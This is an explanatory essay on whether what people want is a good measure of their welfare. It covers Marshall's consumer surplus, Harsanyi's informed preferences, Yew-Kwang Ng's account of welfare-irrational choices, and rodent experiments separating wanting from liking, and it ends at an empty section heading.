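# When wanting is a poor guide to welfare: irrational pursuit of happiness and preference-based measures

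## What does it mean to measure welfare by what people want?

A preference-based measure of welfare estimates how good something is for a person from how strongly the person wants it. Economists use such measures to judge markets and public policies, and to value things that nobody sells, such as good health. Many philosophers similarly think that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Preference-based measures are accurate only if how strongly people want things matches how much those things benefit them. People who pursue their own happiness irrationally can want some things more than those things are worth to them, and a measure based on their wants will then overstate the benefit.

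### Reading a benefit from a price

A standard example comes from Alfred Marshall's textbook *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890. Marshall imagined a man buying tea for his household. At 20 shillings a pound, the man would buy one pound a year. He would buy a second if the price fell to 14 shillings, a third at 10, and one more at each of 6, 4 and 3. The actual price is 2 shillings, and he buys seven pounds.

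Marshall inferred an amount of satisfaction from each of these prices. If the man is only just willing to give 20 shillings for the first pound, it must bring him as much satisfaction as spending 20 shillings on other things would. By the same argument, the second pound is worth at least 14 shillings to him, and so on down to the seventh, worth 2. The seven together are worth 59 shillings to him, but he pays only 14 for them. Marshall called the difference of 45 shillings the consumer's surplus, and took it as the economic measure of the extra satisfaction the man gets from being able to buy tea so cheaply.

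This calculation never measures how much the man enjoys his tea. It uses the price he would pay as a proxy for the strength of his desire because, as Marshall argued, desires can be observed only indirectly, through their outward effects. It then uses the strength of his desire as a proxy for his satisfaction. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics*, the Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou (1951) questioned this second step, pointing out that the satisfaction a person gets from fulfilling a desire is not always proportional to the desire's intensity. People make mistakes about what will satisfy them. Pigou also cited the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who had observed that how great he judged a pleasure to be was not exactly proportional to how strongly it moved his will. Sidgwick's point is the more difficult one for Marshall's method because it applies even when people have no false beliefs.

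A little algebra shows why Pigou's word "proportion" matters. Let d be how strongly the man wants a thing and s the satisfaction it gives him. The number of shillings he would pay for tea is roughly d(tea) divided by d(a shilling's worth of other goods). If everything he buys disappoints him to the same degree, s is the same fraction of d for every good, so the fraction cancels and the price still gives the correct ratio of satisfactions. The ratio is wrong only when the fraction differs between goods. When tea yields half as much satisfaction for a given strength of desire as his other purchases do, his seven pounds of tea are worth 29.5 shillings, not 59, and his surplus falls by about two thirds, from 45 shillings to 15.5.

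(Marshall knew of a separate difficulty, that a pound's worth of satisfaction means much more to a poor man than to a rich one. That is a problem about comparing people, and it would remain even if everyone's desires tracked their satisfactions perfectly.)

### Preference, welfare and happiness

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists call it a revealed preference when they infer it from what someone chooses, and a stated preference when they take it from what someone answers, for instance in a survey. Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to have something, and it can be estimated from either choices or answers. Surveys matter most for things without a market price. In *Interpretations of utility and their implications for the valuation of health*, Dolan and Kahneman (2008) observed that economists' methods for valuing such goods rest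 on preference or desire, and argued that this was the wrong foundation.

Welfare, which philosophers more often call well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry distinguishes it from moral and aesthetic value. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it helps, but it is still an open question whether it is good for the giver. Happiness, a narrower notion, is pleasant feeling minus unpleasant feeling over time. In everyday speech, "happiness" can also mean a passing mood of contentment, and many psychologists use it to mean satisfaction with life as a whole, a judgement that can differ from how the person feels over time.

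Philosophers disagree about whether happiness is all there is to welfare, and they usually sort the answers into three families. On mental state theories, people are well off to the extent that they have certain kinds of experience. In hedonism, the best-known version, only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. On preference satisfaction theories, people are well off to the extent that they get what they prefer. On objective list theories, certain goods, such as health, education and friendship, benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit (1984) gave an influential statement of this division in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, calling the second family "desire-fulfilment" theories.

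Whether and how the tea benefits the man depends on which family of theories we choose. A hedonist thinks he benefits from what he feels because he has the tea. A preference theorist thinks he benefits from having the tea he preferred to other things. Someone who believes in an objective list might say the tea does him no good unless it serves his health or brings him company.

### Constituting welfare and indicating it

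People who measure welfare by preferences may hold that getting what one prefers is itself what makes one better off. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) explains that a preference is satisfied when the preferred state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels satisfied. If a mother wants her son abroad to prosper, her preference is satisfied when he prospers, even if she never hears about it.

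Another view is that preferences are only evidence of welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be. Hausman and McPherson (2009) defended this view in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*. They thought it obvious that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people's preferences are not always self-interested and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. But in their view, cost-benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a policy's effects, does not need welfare to be preference satisfaction. It needs preferences to be reliable evidence of what is good for people, which they are when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

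Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, broke the evidential claim into three assumptions and gave cases in which each of them fails:

- The person has true beliefs about the available options. Someone who does not know that a drink contains arsenic may well choose it.
- The person is a competent judge of what is good for her. Someone in a fragile emotional state may for a time judge badly.
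- The choice aims at the person's own well-being. A mildly hungry woman may give her sandwich to a famished stranger, and a smoker who knows that smoking is bad for her may carry on through weakness of will.

A woman who gives away her lunch is pursuing something other than her own good, and she may be right to do so. A smoker who lights a cigarette has no such purpose. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng calls a choice against one's own welfare "welfare-irrational" when neither ignorance nor concern for others explains it, and the smoker's choice is a natural candidate.

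The evidential reading faces a difficulty, because an economist can't check whether people are good judges of their own welfare without some prior idea of what their welfare is. Hausman proposed relying on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, which most people accept without settling on a theory of welfare. Hersch objected that these platitudes support other measures just as well, including surveys of life satisfaction and statistics of life expectancy. When these measures and people's choices favor different policies, the platitudes give no reason to prefer the choices. The objection seems right, but it still allows preferences to count as one kind of evidence among several. Economists have often treated them as the only kind.

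Some economists accept neither reading. Fumagalli notes that they use "welfare" only as a technical term for a person's preference ranking and claim no further connection with what is good for anyone. The measure then cannot be wrong, but saying that a policy raises welfare only repeats that people prefer it. One might still want governments to give people what they prefer, for example because a democratic government ought to carry out the will of the people. That would be a reason to act on people's preferences, but it wouldn't show whether preferences measure benefit.

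### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

A defender of preferences can reply to the arsenic case that the victim wanted a drink, not arsenic. Preference theorists have built this reply into their theories by asking which of a person's preferences should count, and Fumagalli sorts their answers into three versions.

Actual preferences are the ones a person has when she chooses. Informed preferences are those she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options and circumstances. Ideal preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. The thirsty woman's actual preference is to drink what is in the glass. Once someone has told her about the arsenic, her informed preference is to leave it alone, and her ideal preference is surely the same. Informed and ideal preferences differ in harder cases. A student choosing a career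 can learn a good deal about salaries and working hours and think it over carefully, but nobody can give her complete knowledge of how each career would turn out.

Both the informed and the ideal versions require preferences to be consistent as well as informed. The usual example of consistency is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Ideal theories demand full information and full consistency, while informed theories require less and let the standard vary with the person and the choice. Both measure welfare by what a person's better-informed self would want for her actual self, not what that better-informed self would want for itself. For example, a woman who knew everything about wine might want a rare bottle for herself but still see that it would be wasted on the palate she actually has.

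Critics doubt whether anyone can reconstruct informed preferences, or say what information they require, without relying on an independent view of what is good for people. Even if that objection fails, informed preferences are harder to observe than actual ones. Marshall could infer his man's actual preferences from his purchases, but those purchases don't show what the man would have wanted after careful thought.

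### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists have long used the word "utility" both for how much people want something and for how much it benefits them. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, used it to refer to pleasure and pain. Pigou later complained that some of his colleagues did not distinguish between satisfactions and desiredness when they used it. In modern economics, its standard technical meaning is a numerical representation of preferences, so a higher number for A than for B means only that the person ranks A above B.

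In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) proposed separate terms for different meanings of utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions. Researchers infer it from choices, or from indirect methods such as asking people what they would be willing to pay. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels. Its most basic form, instant utility, is the pleasure or distress of a single moment. Remembered utility is a person's later judgment of a whole episode, and predicted utility is a belief about how an outcome will feel.

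Their example is a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters. The right one works normally, but the left one gives him an electric shock whenever he takes out the toast. He gasps and jerks his hand away, so the shock clearly hurts. By the next morning he has forgotten it, so he predicts no pain from the left toaster and is indifferent between the two. The toasters therefore have equal decision utility for him, even though their experienced utilities are far apart. An economist who watched only his choices would conclude that the toasters were equally good for him.

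An outcome such as a holiday or an operation lasts longer than a moment, so Kahneman and colleagues also needed a rule for adding moments up. They derived one from three axioms. Adding a stretch of neutral feeling to an experience leaves its total utility unchanged. Raising the feeling at any moment never lowers the total. And replacing one part of an experience with a better part makes the whole better. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that experiences rank according to

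total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where u(t) is instant utility at time t and v is a function that never decreases and that gives neutral feeling the value zero. It follows that the order of the good and bad moments makes no difference, and that an extra stretch of pain can never improve an experience. Any effect that one moment has on a later one, through memory or anticipation for example, must already show up in how the later moment feels. Remembered utility does not have to obey this rule. Where it departs from it, people who choose by memory can end up choosing more pain.

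The formula is a standard for how an episode feels, and it was not meant to imply that pleasure and pain are all that matter. It applies only where a separate value judgement has already picked out experience as a relevant way to evaluate the outcome. In the original analysis, this is true of some human outcomes but not all.

### The measurement assumption

Preference-based measures of welfare assume that if a person wants A more than B, then A is better for that person. Marshall's calculation requires a stronger assumption, because it uses how strong the man's desires are as well as their order. A person could rank every option correctly and still want the best one far more than its advantage justifies. His choices between the options would then be sound, but the surplus computed from his willingness to pay would be wrong.

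Whether evidence counts against the assumption depends on one's theory of welfare. For a hedonist, the assumption means that decision utility ranks outcomes in the same order as total experienced utility, so the amnesic is a clear counterexample. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences can agree that the man is in pain but deny that this alone refutes the assumption. On that view, the problem is that his preference is badly informed, since he would presumably rank the toasters differently if he knew about the shock. The hedonist would find it much harder to argue against the assumption using someone who knew exactly how an option would feel and still wanted it.

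The assumption has appealed to economists partly because choices are observable and feelings, on the usual view, are not. Pigou, despite his doubts about desire, wrote that choice provides an objective test of which of two satisfactions is greater for a given person, though he added that strictly it shows only which one the person expects to be greater. Kahneman and colleagues identified two arguments behind economists' neglect of experience. The first is that experience can't be observed or measured. The second is that measuring it is unnecessary, because rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose whatever brings them, so their choices contain all the information there is. Kahneman and colleagues rejected both arguments. Against the first, they argued that pleasure and pain are no more subjective than the loudness of a noise, which psychologists measure routinely.

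The two arguments are independent, and economists can give up the second while keeping much of the first. Hausman, who denied that welfare consists in preference satisfaction, nevertheless argued in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010) that welfare economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction than by happiness. Dolan and Kahneman drew the opposite conclusion, at least for health. They argued that decision utility is unlikely to yield meaningful data about what different experiences are like, so economists should develop measures of experience itself.

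The assumption's other attraction is that it seems to rule out paternalism. If people's wants show what is good for them, an official has no grounds for overruling those wants for people's own good. Economists call this deference to buyers' choices consumer sovereignty. Kahneman and colleagues did not want to overturn the conclusion, but they thought this argument for it was weak. Freedom is valuable, and those with the power to coerce may abuse that power. Neither reason for deference depends on people generally choosing what is best for them. An official could leave the amnesic free to use whichever toaster he likes and still count the shock as a loss.

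## When is the pursuit of happiness irrational?

The man with amnesia chose badly because he did not know that one of his toasters would shock him, and telling him would have corrected his preference. But the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that people sometimes want the option that will make them less happy even when they know how it is likely to turn out and have nobody else's interests in mind. If he is right, correcting people's beliefs won't make their preferences an accurate measure of their welfare.

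### Ng's argument

In *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, Ng (1999) was replying to the economist John Harsanyi, who wanted ethics and welfare economics to rely on informed preferences. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi defined these as the preferences a person would have with all the relevant information and after making full use of it. (This is a demanding standard, closer to what Fumagalli calls ideal preferences.) Ng accepted Harsanyi's reasons for distrusting actual preferences, but he thought the same reasons also counted against informed ones. His argument runs roughly as follows:

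1. A person's welfare is the same thing as the person's happiness.
2. When people prefer an option that gives them less happiness, the cause is ignorance, concern for others, or irrationality.
3. Full information removes ignorance, and concern for others plays no part in a choice that affects only the chooser.
4. Fully informed people still make some choices that affect only themselves and that leave them less happy.
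5. Those choices are irrational, and the preferences behind them are a bad guide to welfare.

Ng's list of causes covers every case because irrationality includes whatever the other two don't explain, but the classification doesn't identify what goes wrong in an irrational choice. The argument therefore depends on two other claims, that welfare is happiness and that informed people do choose less of it for themselves. Ng (1990) expected the word "irrational" to cause trouble, and noted in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism* that some readers might prefer "welfare-irrational".

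Ng's idea of happiness is close to the total experienced utility of Kahneman and colleagues. In *From preference to happiness* (2003), he granted that beautiful views and good meals feel different, but said he would not care which he was enjoying if the intensity were the same and neither affected other people or his own future.

### Counting other people's happiness twice

A mother who makes a sacrifice for her child may be happier for it, because she enjoys seeing the child do well. This enjoyment, which Ng calls the minding effect, is part of her own happiness. She may also be willing to make the sacrifice even when her pleasure in the child's success doesn't make up for what she loses. Ng calls this the concerning effect, and it changes what she prefers without making her any happier.

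Several economists told Ng that the concerning effect was impossible, because anyone who chooses a sacrifice must be happier with it than without it. He answered with a thought experiment in which a devil gives someone two seconds to press one of two buttons. The first gives her 1,000 trillion units of happiness and sends everyone else on earth to hell. The second gives her 999 trillion units and everyone else a pleasant life. If she presses neither, everyone goes to hell. She will forget the choice immediately, so she can't feel guilty or proud afterwards. Ng expected most people to press the second button, even though the first would make them happier. Anyone who would do so cares about other people for more than how they make her feel.

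Ng used a two-person society to show what happens when an economist adds up such preferences. Person 1 cares only about his own happiness, so the strength of his preference for a state of affairs, u1, equals his happiness in it, w1. Person 2 also cares about person 1's happiness, at half the weight she gives her own, so u2 = w2 + 0.5w1.

| | State x | State y | State z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's happiness (w1) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
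| Person 2's happiness (w2) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Total happiness | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Person 1's preference (u1) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Person 2's preference (u2) | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Total preference | 10 | 11 | 17 |

If only x and y are possible, total happiness is higher in x, by 9 to 8, while total preference is higher in y, by 11 to 10. Ng thought it clear that society should choose x. Adding the preferences gives u1 + u2 = 1.5w1 + w2, so person 1's happiness gets one and a half times the weight of person 2's. The worse-off person has 2 units of happiness in both states, and the better-off person has 7 in x and 6 in y. Any rule that treats the two people alike and counts more happiness as better will therefore choose x, even if it doesn't add their happiness together.

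Person 2 prefers x to y, by 8 to 5, even after taking person 1 into account. Total preference favours y only because it includes her concern for him, so her generosity leads to a result she doesn't want.

Someone might think it fair for person 1's welfare to count for more, since two people want him to do well. Ng compared this with laws against parental neglect. Most parents care enough about their children that the state leaves family decisions to them. When parents don't care enough, the law should make the child's welfare count as much as theirs, but making it count for more would overcorrect.

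He wanted to count some of what people feel about each other. Suppose that one of two people must die and a lottery will decide which. They are alike except that one has many relatives who love her and the other has no close friends. Most people would hope that the first survives, because her death would cause more grief. That grief is the relatives' own unhappiness, so counting it doesn't count anything twice.

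Double counting is a different problem from irrationality. Person 2 would be happier in x than in z, by 7 to 5, but she prefers z because person 1 does so much better there. Her preference is a misleading measure of her own happiness, but she hasn't made a mistake. An economist who knew how much of her preference was concern for person 1 could subtract that part and recover the correct figure. Double counting also arises only when someone adds up several people's preferences, whereas irrational preferences would misrepresent welfare even if society had only one member.

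### Why people might choose less happiness

Ng considers neglect of the future, which Pigou had blamed on a "faulty telescopic faculty", one of the main causes of irrational choice. Preferring money now to money later can be rational, because a dollar today can earn interest. It may also be reasonable to discount future happiness slightly because one might not live to enjoy it, though that risk is small for a healthy person. Ng regards any further discount on future happiness as probably irrational.

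Ng's most extreme example is a young man he met while surveying people about their savings. The man saved nothing and said he still would not save if the annual interest rate were hundreds of percent. He changed his answer only when Ng asked whether he would save a dollar if it became a million dollars the next year. Ng ruled out one reasonable explanation by checking that the man didn't expect to die early from an illness, but the man may have needed all his money that year or not believed in the interest rates. Neglect of future money is also weaker evidence of irrationality than neglect of future happiness would be.

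The other main cause is the strength of biological drives, which evolved because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they made them happy. In *Happiness, life satisfaction, or subjective well-being*, Ng (2017) described a "Mr. C", who believes that one should maximise expected happiness, the average happiness of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He is alone in a hotel room with an attractive and willing woman. He calculates that sleeping with her would lower his own expected happiness because of the small risk of contracting AIDS, but he admits that he would do it anyway if she were beautiful enough.

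Ng was confident that at least 70 percent of adult men were like Mr. C, and he included himself. In 1999, he had estimated that at least 10 in 100 average men had made such a choice. These are guesses, and he offered little support for them beyond how common prostitution and extramarital sex are. How often men take such risks doesn't show how they expected the risks to affect their own happiness. Mr. C is more useful as a description of what an informed, self-interested and irrational choice would look like. He accepts the aim of maximising his expected happiness, does the calculation himself, and acts against the result.

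Many of Ng's other causes are more ordinary. Someone watching television may keep watching while admitting that she would be better off getting up, even counting the small effort it takes. People pursue revenge even when they lose more by it than they gain in satisfaction. They can be too afraid of danger, or stick to a habit or rule after they know it no longer does anyone any good.

In his 1990 paper, Ng separated irrational preferences that people recognise from those that they don't. The television watcher recognises hers, as does someone who regrets a choice he made when he was drunk or upset. Ng thought that recognised irrational preferences were similar to mistakes caused by ignorance, and that welfare should clearly replace them. When people don't agree that anything is wrong with their choices, Ng would usually respect their preferences in practice, on liberal grounds, but he held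 that welfare was still what ultimately mattered.

### The man who starved himself for a phone

Ng's best-known example comes from a March 1997 report in a Hong Kong newspaper about a man in Tianjin who earned a little over 600 yuan a month and had life savings of 5,000. He decided to buy a mobile phone that cost more than 9,000 yuan, though he didn't need it for work. He cut his spending on everything, including food, and after more than four months of half-starving himself he bought the phone with the help of a 2,000-yuan loan from relatives. His savings and the loan came to 7,000 yuan, so he must have put aside most of his pay in those months. He fainted while cycling from one friend's house to another to show off the phone, and ended up in hospital.

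Ng doubted that the pleasure of showing off the phone could have made up for what it cost the man, even if he hadn't fainted. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why he bought the phone. Any of at least four faults could have led him to buy it.

He may have been wrong about what the purchase would lead to. Perhaps he thought his friends would be more impressed than they were, or didn't realise that months of hunger could make him faint. Harsanyi gave the example of a man with pneumonia who wants one medicine because he wrongly believes it works better than another. On Ng's classification, such mistakes are ignorance, not irrationality, and information would correct them.

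He may have accurately foreseen both the hunger and the admiration but given four months of hunger too little weight in his decision. In that case, telling him the facts again wouldn't help, because he already knows them. Neglect of the future is a fault of this kind.

He may have weighed everything correctly, decided the phone wasn't worth it, and bought it anyway. Like Mr. C, he would then have failed to act on his own judgement. Harsanyi discussed a drug addict who concludes after careful thought that he would be better off without the drug but can seldom resist it. If the addict shows he is serious about stopping, such as by seeking medical help, Harsanyi took his considered judgement to be his real preference. His informed preference is then accurate, and only his behaviour is misleading. Harsanyi applied the same test to an addict who thinks just as carefully but decides he would be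 better off continuing, and whose informed preference is therefore for the drug.

A person may also act under a compulsion. Harsanyi's example is a person with a neurosis who washes his hands a very large number of times a day. This behaviour is partly voluntary, but Harsanyi thought it went against the person's true preferences, and he called the preference behind it spurious. He also called preferences spurious when they are based on self-deception, as when people persuade themselves that they have a fashionable taste.

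Harsanyi's theory therefore already corrects for false beliefs, failures to act on one's own judgement, and compulsion. Miscounting is harder for him, because a fully informed and reflective person could still give the future too little weight. He could reply that someone who neglects the future isn't making full use of the information, but then he needs a standard for how much weight the future should get. If the standard is how much happiness the future will contain, informed preferences become a roundabout way of measuring happiness, the thing Ng recommended measuring. If the standard is whatever weight the person would give the future on reflection, Harsanyi has to accept that neglecting it is sometimes in a person's interest.

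Ng also argued that Harsanyi could not explain the hand-washing case without appealing to happiness. Curing the man would be good, but depriving him of water before he is cured would be bad, because he would be very uncomfortable. If his preference for washing is spurious and doesn't count, something else must explain why it matters that he can't wash. Ng's explanation was that a cure makes him happier and a lack of water makes him less happy. This is a good answer, but a preference theorist has another. The man presumably wants to be rid of the compulsion and to avoid distress while he has it. Both can be genuine, informed preferences even if the urge to wash is not.

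### Being cautious with happiness itself

Ng thinks people also make a mistake about risk, which he calls the fallacy of diminishing marginal utility of utility. Marginal utility is the extra benefit from one more unit of something. Most people get less happiness from each additional dollar as they become richer, so the marginal utility of money diminishes. This makes caution about money sensible. Suppose a person's happiness is ten times the square root of the number of dollars she receives. A sure $45 gives her about 67 units of happiness. An even chance of $0 or $100 gives her 0 or 100 units, for an average of 50. She does better to take the $45, although the gamble pays $50 on average.

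Now suppose that someone offers her happiness directly. She can have 45 units for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100 units. Many people would take the 45 here too. But the units already allow for extra money bringing less and less happiness, and they can also include any anxiety about the gamble or regret at losing it. The gamble yields 50 units on average, so she gives up 5 expected units by taking the sure option. On Ng's view, she is treating happiness as if it were money and allowing for diminishing returns twice. He argued that happiness is the final aim, so extra units of it cannot bring less and less of something further.

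Greene and Baron (2001) found evidence of this way of thinking in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*. They asked people to judge different distributions of money or life expectancy, and then to judge the same distributions described by the utility of each outcome, according to the participants' own ratings. Participants were less sensitive to changes at the high end of the scale in both cases, even though their ratings had already allowed for this. In one experiment, which used gambles, people were risk averse about utility as well as money. Greene and Baron concluded that people were applying a sensible rule of thumb too broadly. The experiments show that people are cautious about utility, but showing that this caution is mistaken requires a further argument.

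Some philosophers think they aren't wrong. Lara Buchak has argued that a rational person may care about the spread of an option's possible outcomes as well as their average. A cautious person might give the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of one quarter instead of one half. The gamble is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her, so she prefers the sure 45. She hasn't made the mistake Ng describes, because she agrees that the hundredth unit of happiness is as good as the first. But she doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing, and she thinks the average is a poor guide when she will get only one of the two outcomes.

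Ng tried to prove that this attitude is unreasonable. His argument starts from the fact that people can't notice very small differences. Someone whose ideal amount of sugar in coffee is 1.8 spoons may not be able to tell it from 1.79. Ng's axiom is that a gamble between two equally likely outcomes must get better if one outcome becomes unnoticeably worse and the other becomes noticeably better. If U is the utility that describes a person's choices between gambles, the axiom implies that every noticeable improvement adds more to U than any unnoticeable loss takes away. It follows that a barely noticeable improvement adds the same amount to U whether the person is miserable or already very happy. If we measure happiness by counting these barely noticeable steps, a person who obeys the axiom and the standard assumptions about risky choice will always maximise expected happiness.

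The axiom is attractive when applied to one small change, but the cautious person has a principled reason to reject it. Suppose a change lowers the worse outcome by just under one step, too little to notice, and raises the better outcome by one full step. She gives the worse outcome a weight of three quarters, so the loss counts for nearly 0.75 and the gain for only 0.25, and she turns the change down. Ng's proof shows that caution about happiness conflicts with a plausible assumption, but it doesn't show that such caution is a miscalculation.

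A further question is what "45 units of happiness" means. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to some of Harsanyi's earlier work, arguing that a utility scale derived from choices between gambles need not measure well-being. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves defended Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own to check such a scale against. If the same is true of happiness, we have to decide how to measure it before asking whether people are too cautious with it. A scale built in the standard way from people's choices between gambles rules out risk aversion about happiness by definition. We can therefore ask whether people are too cautious only if something else fixes the scale, such as Ng's barely noticeable steps.

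The answer matters a good deal for preference-based measures. A person who values the gamble at 25 units would give up almost half its expected happiness to avoid the risk. Her willingness to pay for safety overstates what safety is worth to her if Ng is right, but if Buchak is right, it may accurately measure something she has good reason to want.

### Wanting something other than happiness

The most obvious problem with Ng's definition is that it counts people as irrational for knowingly valuing something other than happiness. When Sigmund Freud was dying of a painful illness, he refused strong painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be unable to think clearly. Harsanyi mentioned the case as an example of a considered judgement about one's own interests. By Ng's definition, Freud's choice was irrational unless clear thinking made him happier overall or he refused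 the drugs for other people's sake. Yet he doesn't seem to have misunderstood his situation or lacked self-control. Calling him irrational requires assuming that his welfare consisted entirely in how he felt, which his choice seems to put in doubt.

In his 2022 book *Happiness*, Ng considered a similar case involving two scholars. One is ill and distressed for most of her life but works exhausting hours, makes important discoveries, and wins a Nobel Prize just before she dies. The other has a happy life and an undistinguished career. Ng accepted that some people would prefer the first life, and that the prizewinner could rationally prefer it if she thought her discoveries would make others happier. This justification does not cover a scientist who makes the same sacrifice because she wants to know the truth.

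Harsanyi thought such desires were respectable. He called a desire autonomous if it isn't based on the expected pleasure of satisfying it or the pain of leaving it unsatisfied. He argued that people want real achievements and real affection, and would not settle for an illusion of them, even one they could never detect. They sometimes look for information out of curiosity, without considering whether they will enjoy having it. Pleasure often depends on an existing desire. A fan is pleased when her team wins only because she wanted it to win.

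Ng agreed that many desires don't aim at happiness, but denied that satisfying them is good in itself. If it were, he asked, why would Harsanyi exclude spurious preferences? He also gave an example in which a woman finds a box in her office and wants to open it, but a colleague takes it away. If the box contains a poisonous snake, Harsanyi can say that her wish to open it was uninformed. In another version, the box contains a photograph of a soldier raping her mother. She knows this and is still too curious not to look, though looking would disturb her deeply and do nobody any good. Ng thought the colleague would be right to take the box, and said he would be most grateful in her place.

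The example shows that satisfying an informed desire can make a person worse off overall. It doesn't show that knowledge is worthless in itself, because someone who values both knowledge and happiness can say that the distress far outweighs the value of the knowledge. The woman's gratitude also supports Harsanyi's view more than Ng acknowledged. If she would be grateful on reflection, she has a considered preference not to see the photograph, and her curiosity resembles the addict's craving. Freud's case differs because, as far as we know, he had no second thoughts.

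Under Ng's definition, a whole community's preference can also be imperfectly rational. In the 1960s, Singapore's government took over a cemetery for public development, and families had to rebury their dead elsewhere. Ng thought that most of the children of the dead would have refused millions of US dollars to allow this, so a cost-benefit analysis based on their preferences would have rejected the project. He believed that it nevertheless improved welfare. Once the government had decided, the families saw the matter as out of their hands and suffered little. Since he doubted that the dead can have any welfare, he classified the families' preference as imperfectly rational. (He added that the case was unusual and did not justify autocratic government in general.) But a daughter who wants her mother's grave left alone may not be mainly concerned with her own feelings. She may have lost something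 she had reason to value even if she wasn't very distressed afterwards.

Ng has conceded that his definition is controversial, and suggested that readers who dislike it take "irrational" to mean irrational according to the objective of maximising welfare. This makes the claim easier to accept but weaker, because Freud could agree that refusing painkillers was a poor way to maximise his happiness and reply that he was not trying to maximise it.

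Not everyone can give this reply. Mr. C wants to maximise his expected happiness and knows he is failing to. The television watcher admits she would be better off getting up. If the man in Tianjin bought his phone to be happier and gave too little weight to his hunger, he too failed at something he was trying to do. These people made mistakes by their own standards, so we can call their choices irrational without deciding whether welfare consists only of happiness.

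## Why can people want what they do not enjoy?

Ng's label "irrational" doesn't explain why his television watcher stays in her chair when she knows she would be better off getting up. A possible explanation is neuroscientists' finding that the brain systems that make an animal pursue a reward are partly separate from those that make the reward pleasant, so one can change while the other stays the same.

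Much of the evidence comes from Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan. They call the pull of a reward "wanting" and the pleasure it gives "liking". Wanting in this sense is different from judging that something is worth having, so an addict can sincerely intend to quit and still feel the pull of the drug.

### Reading pleasure from a rat's face

Researchers usually inferred how much an animal enjoyed food from what it chose, how much it ate or how hard it would work to get it, much as Marshall inferred a man's satisfaction from the price he would pay for tea. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, pointed out that this method cannot reveal a difference between wanting and liking, because it measures both by the same behaviour.

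They used facial reactions instead. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they can have learned to fake or hide them. Rats react similarly. They stick out their tongues and lick their paws after tasting sugar, and gape, shake their heads and rub their chins after tasting bitter quinine. An experimenter runs a millilitre of liquid into the rat's mouth through a tube over one minute, films its face, and counts the reactions in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the liquid, so the count doesn't depend on whether it would have sought the liquid out.

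The reactions also change when the liquid stays the same. Morphine increases a rat's pleasure reactions to sugar, and damage to a region called the ventral pallidum can make a rat gape at it.

### Taking dopamine away and adding more

Dopamine is a chemical that certain brain cells use to signal to others. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought it produced pleasure. Berridge recalled in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he and his colleagues thought so too and assumed wanting and liking were two aspects of the same thing.

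To test this, Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons, and 10 others with the same fluid without the poison. Twelve of the poisoned rats never ate voluntarily during the experiment, even with food in front of them, so the researchers kept them alive by feeding them through a tube. These 12 had lost an average of 90 percent of their dopamine in one of the two brain areas measured, and 74 percent in the other. Three had lost more than 99 percent in both.

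These rats made as many pleasure reactions to sugar as the healthy rats did, though they should have made fewer if dopamine produced pleasure. They also reacted more to a strong solution than to a weak one, and gaped at quinine as usual. In an earlier study, Berridge and Robinson had left rats with about 15 percent of their dopamine, which might have been enough to keep sugar pleasant. That explanation is hard to believe for the three rats in the later study that had lost almost all of their dopamine, though three is a small number.

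The rats' faces seem to reflect an evaluation in the forebrain rather than only a reflex, and that evaluation can change without dopamine. Rats still make these faces after surgeons disconnect the forebrain from the brainstem, but they can no longer change their reactions when they learn something new about a taste. To test whether dopamine-depleted rats could, Berridge and Robinson gave eight of them an unfamiliar sweet drink and then injected them with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After three such pairings, the rats' reactions to the drink had shifted from pleasure to disgust, as they had in healthy rats. Of the three most depleted rats, two made no pleasure reactions, but one still made many.

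Peciña and colleagues (2003), in *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards*, tested the effect of extra dopamine. They began with 12 ordinary mice and 12 mutants that had 70 percent more dopamine outside their brain cells, and trained them to run along a passage to a piece of sweet breakfast cereal. During training, the mutants paused 1.3 times per trial on average, compared with 15.2 times for the ordinary mice. They turned back 2.5 times, compared with 12.5. The mutants were no faster while running, so the extra dopamine seems to have made them less distractible. But they made no more pleasure reactions to sugar water than the ordinary mice, and made fewer at the highest concentration.

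With more practice, the ordinary mice reached the cereal just as quickly as the mutants. The mutants may therefore have learned faster as well as wanted the cereal more, a possibility that Peciña and colleagues left open.

### Wanting something that has always been unpleasant

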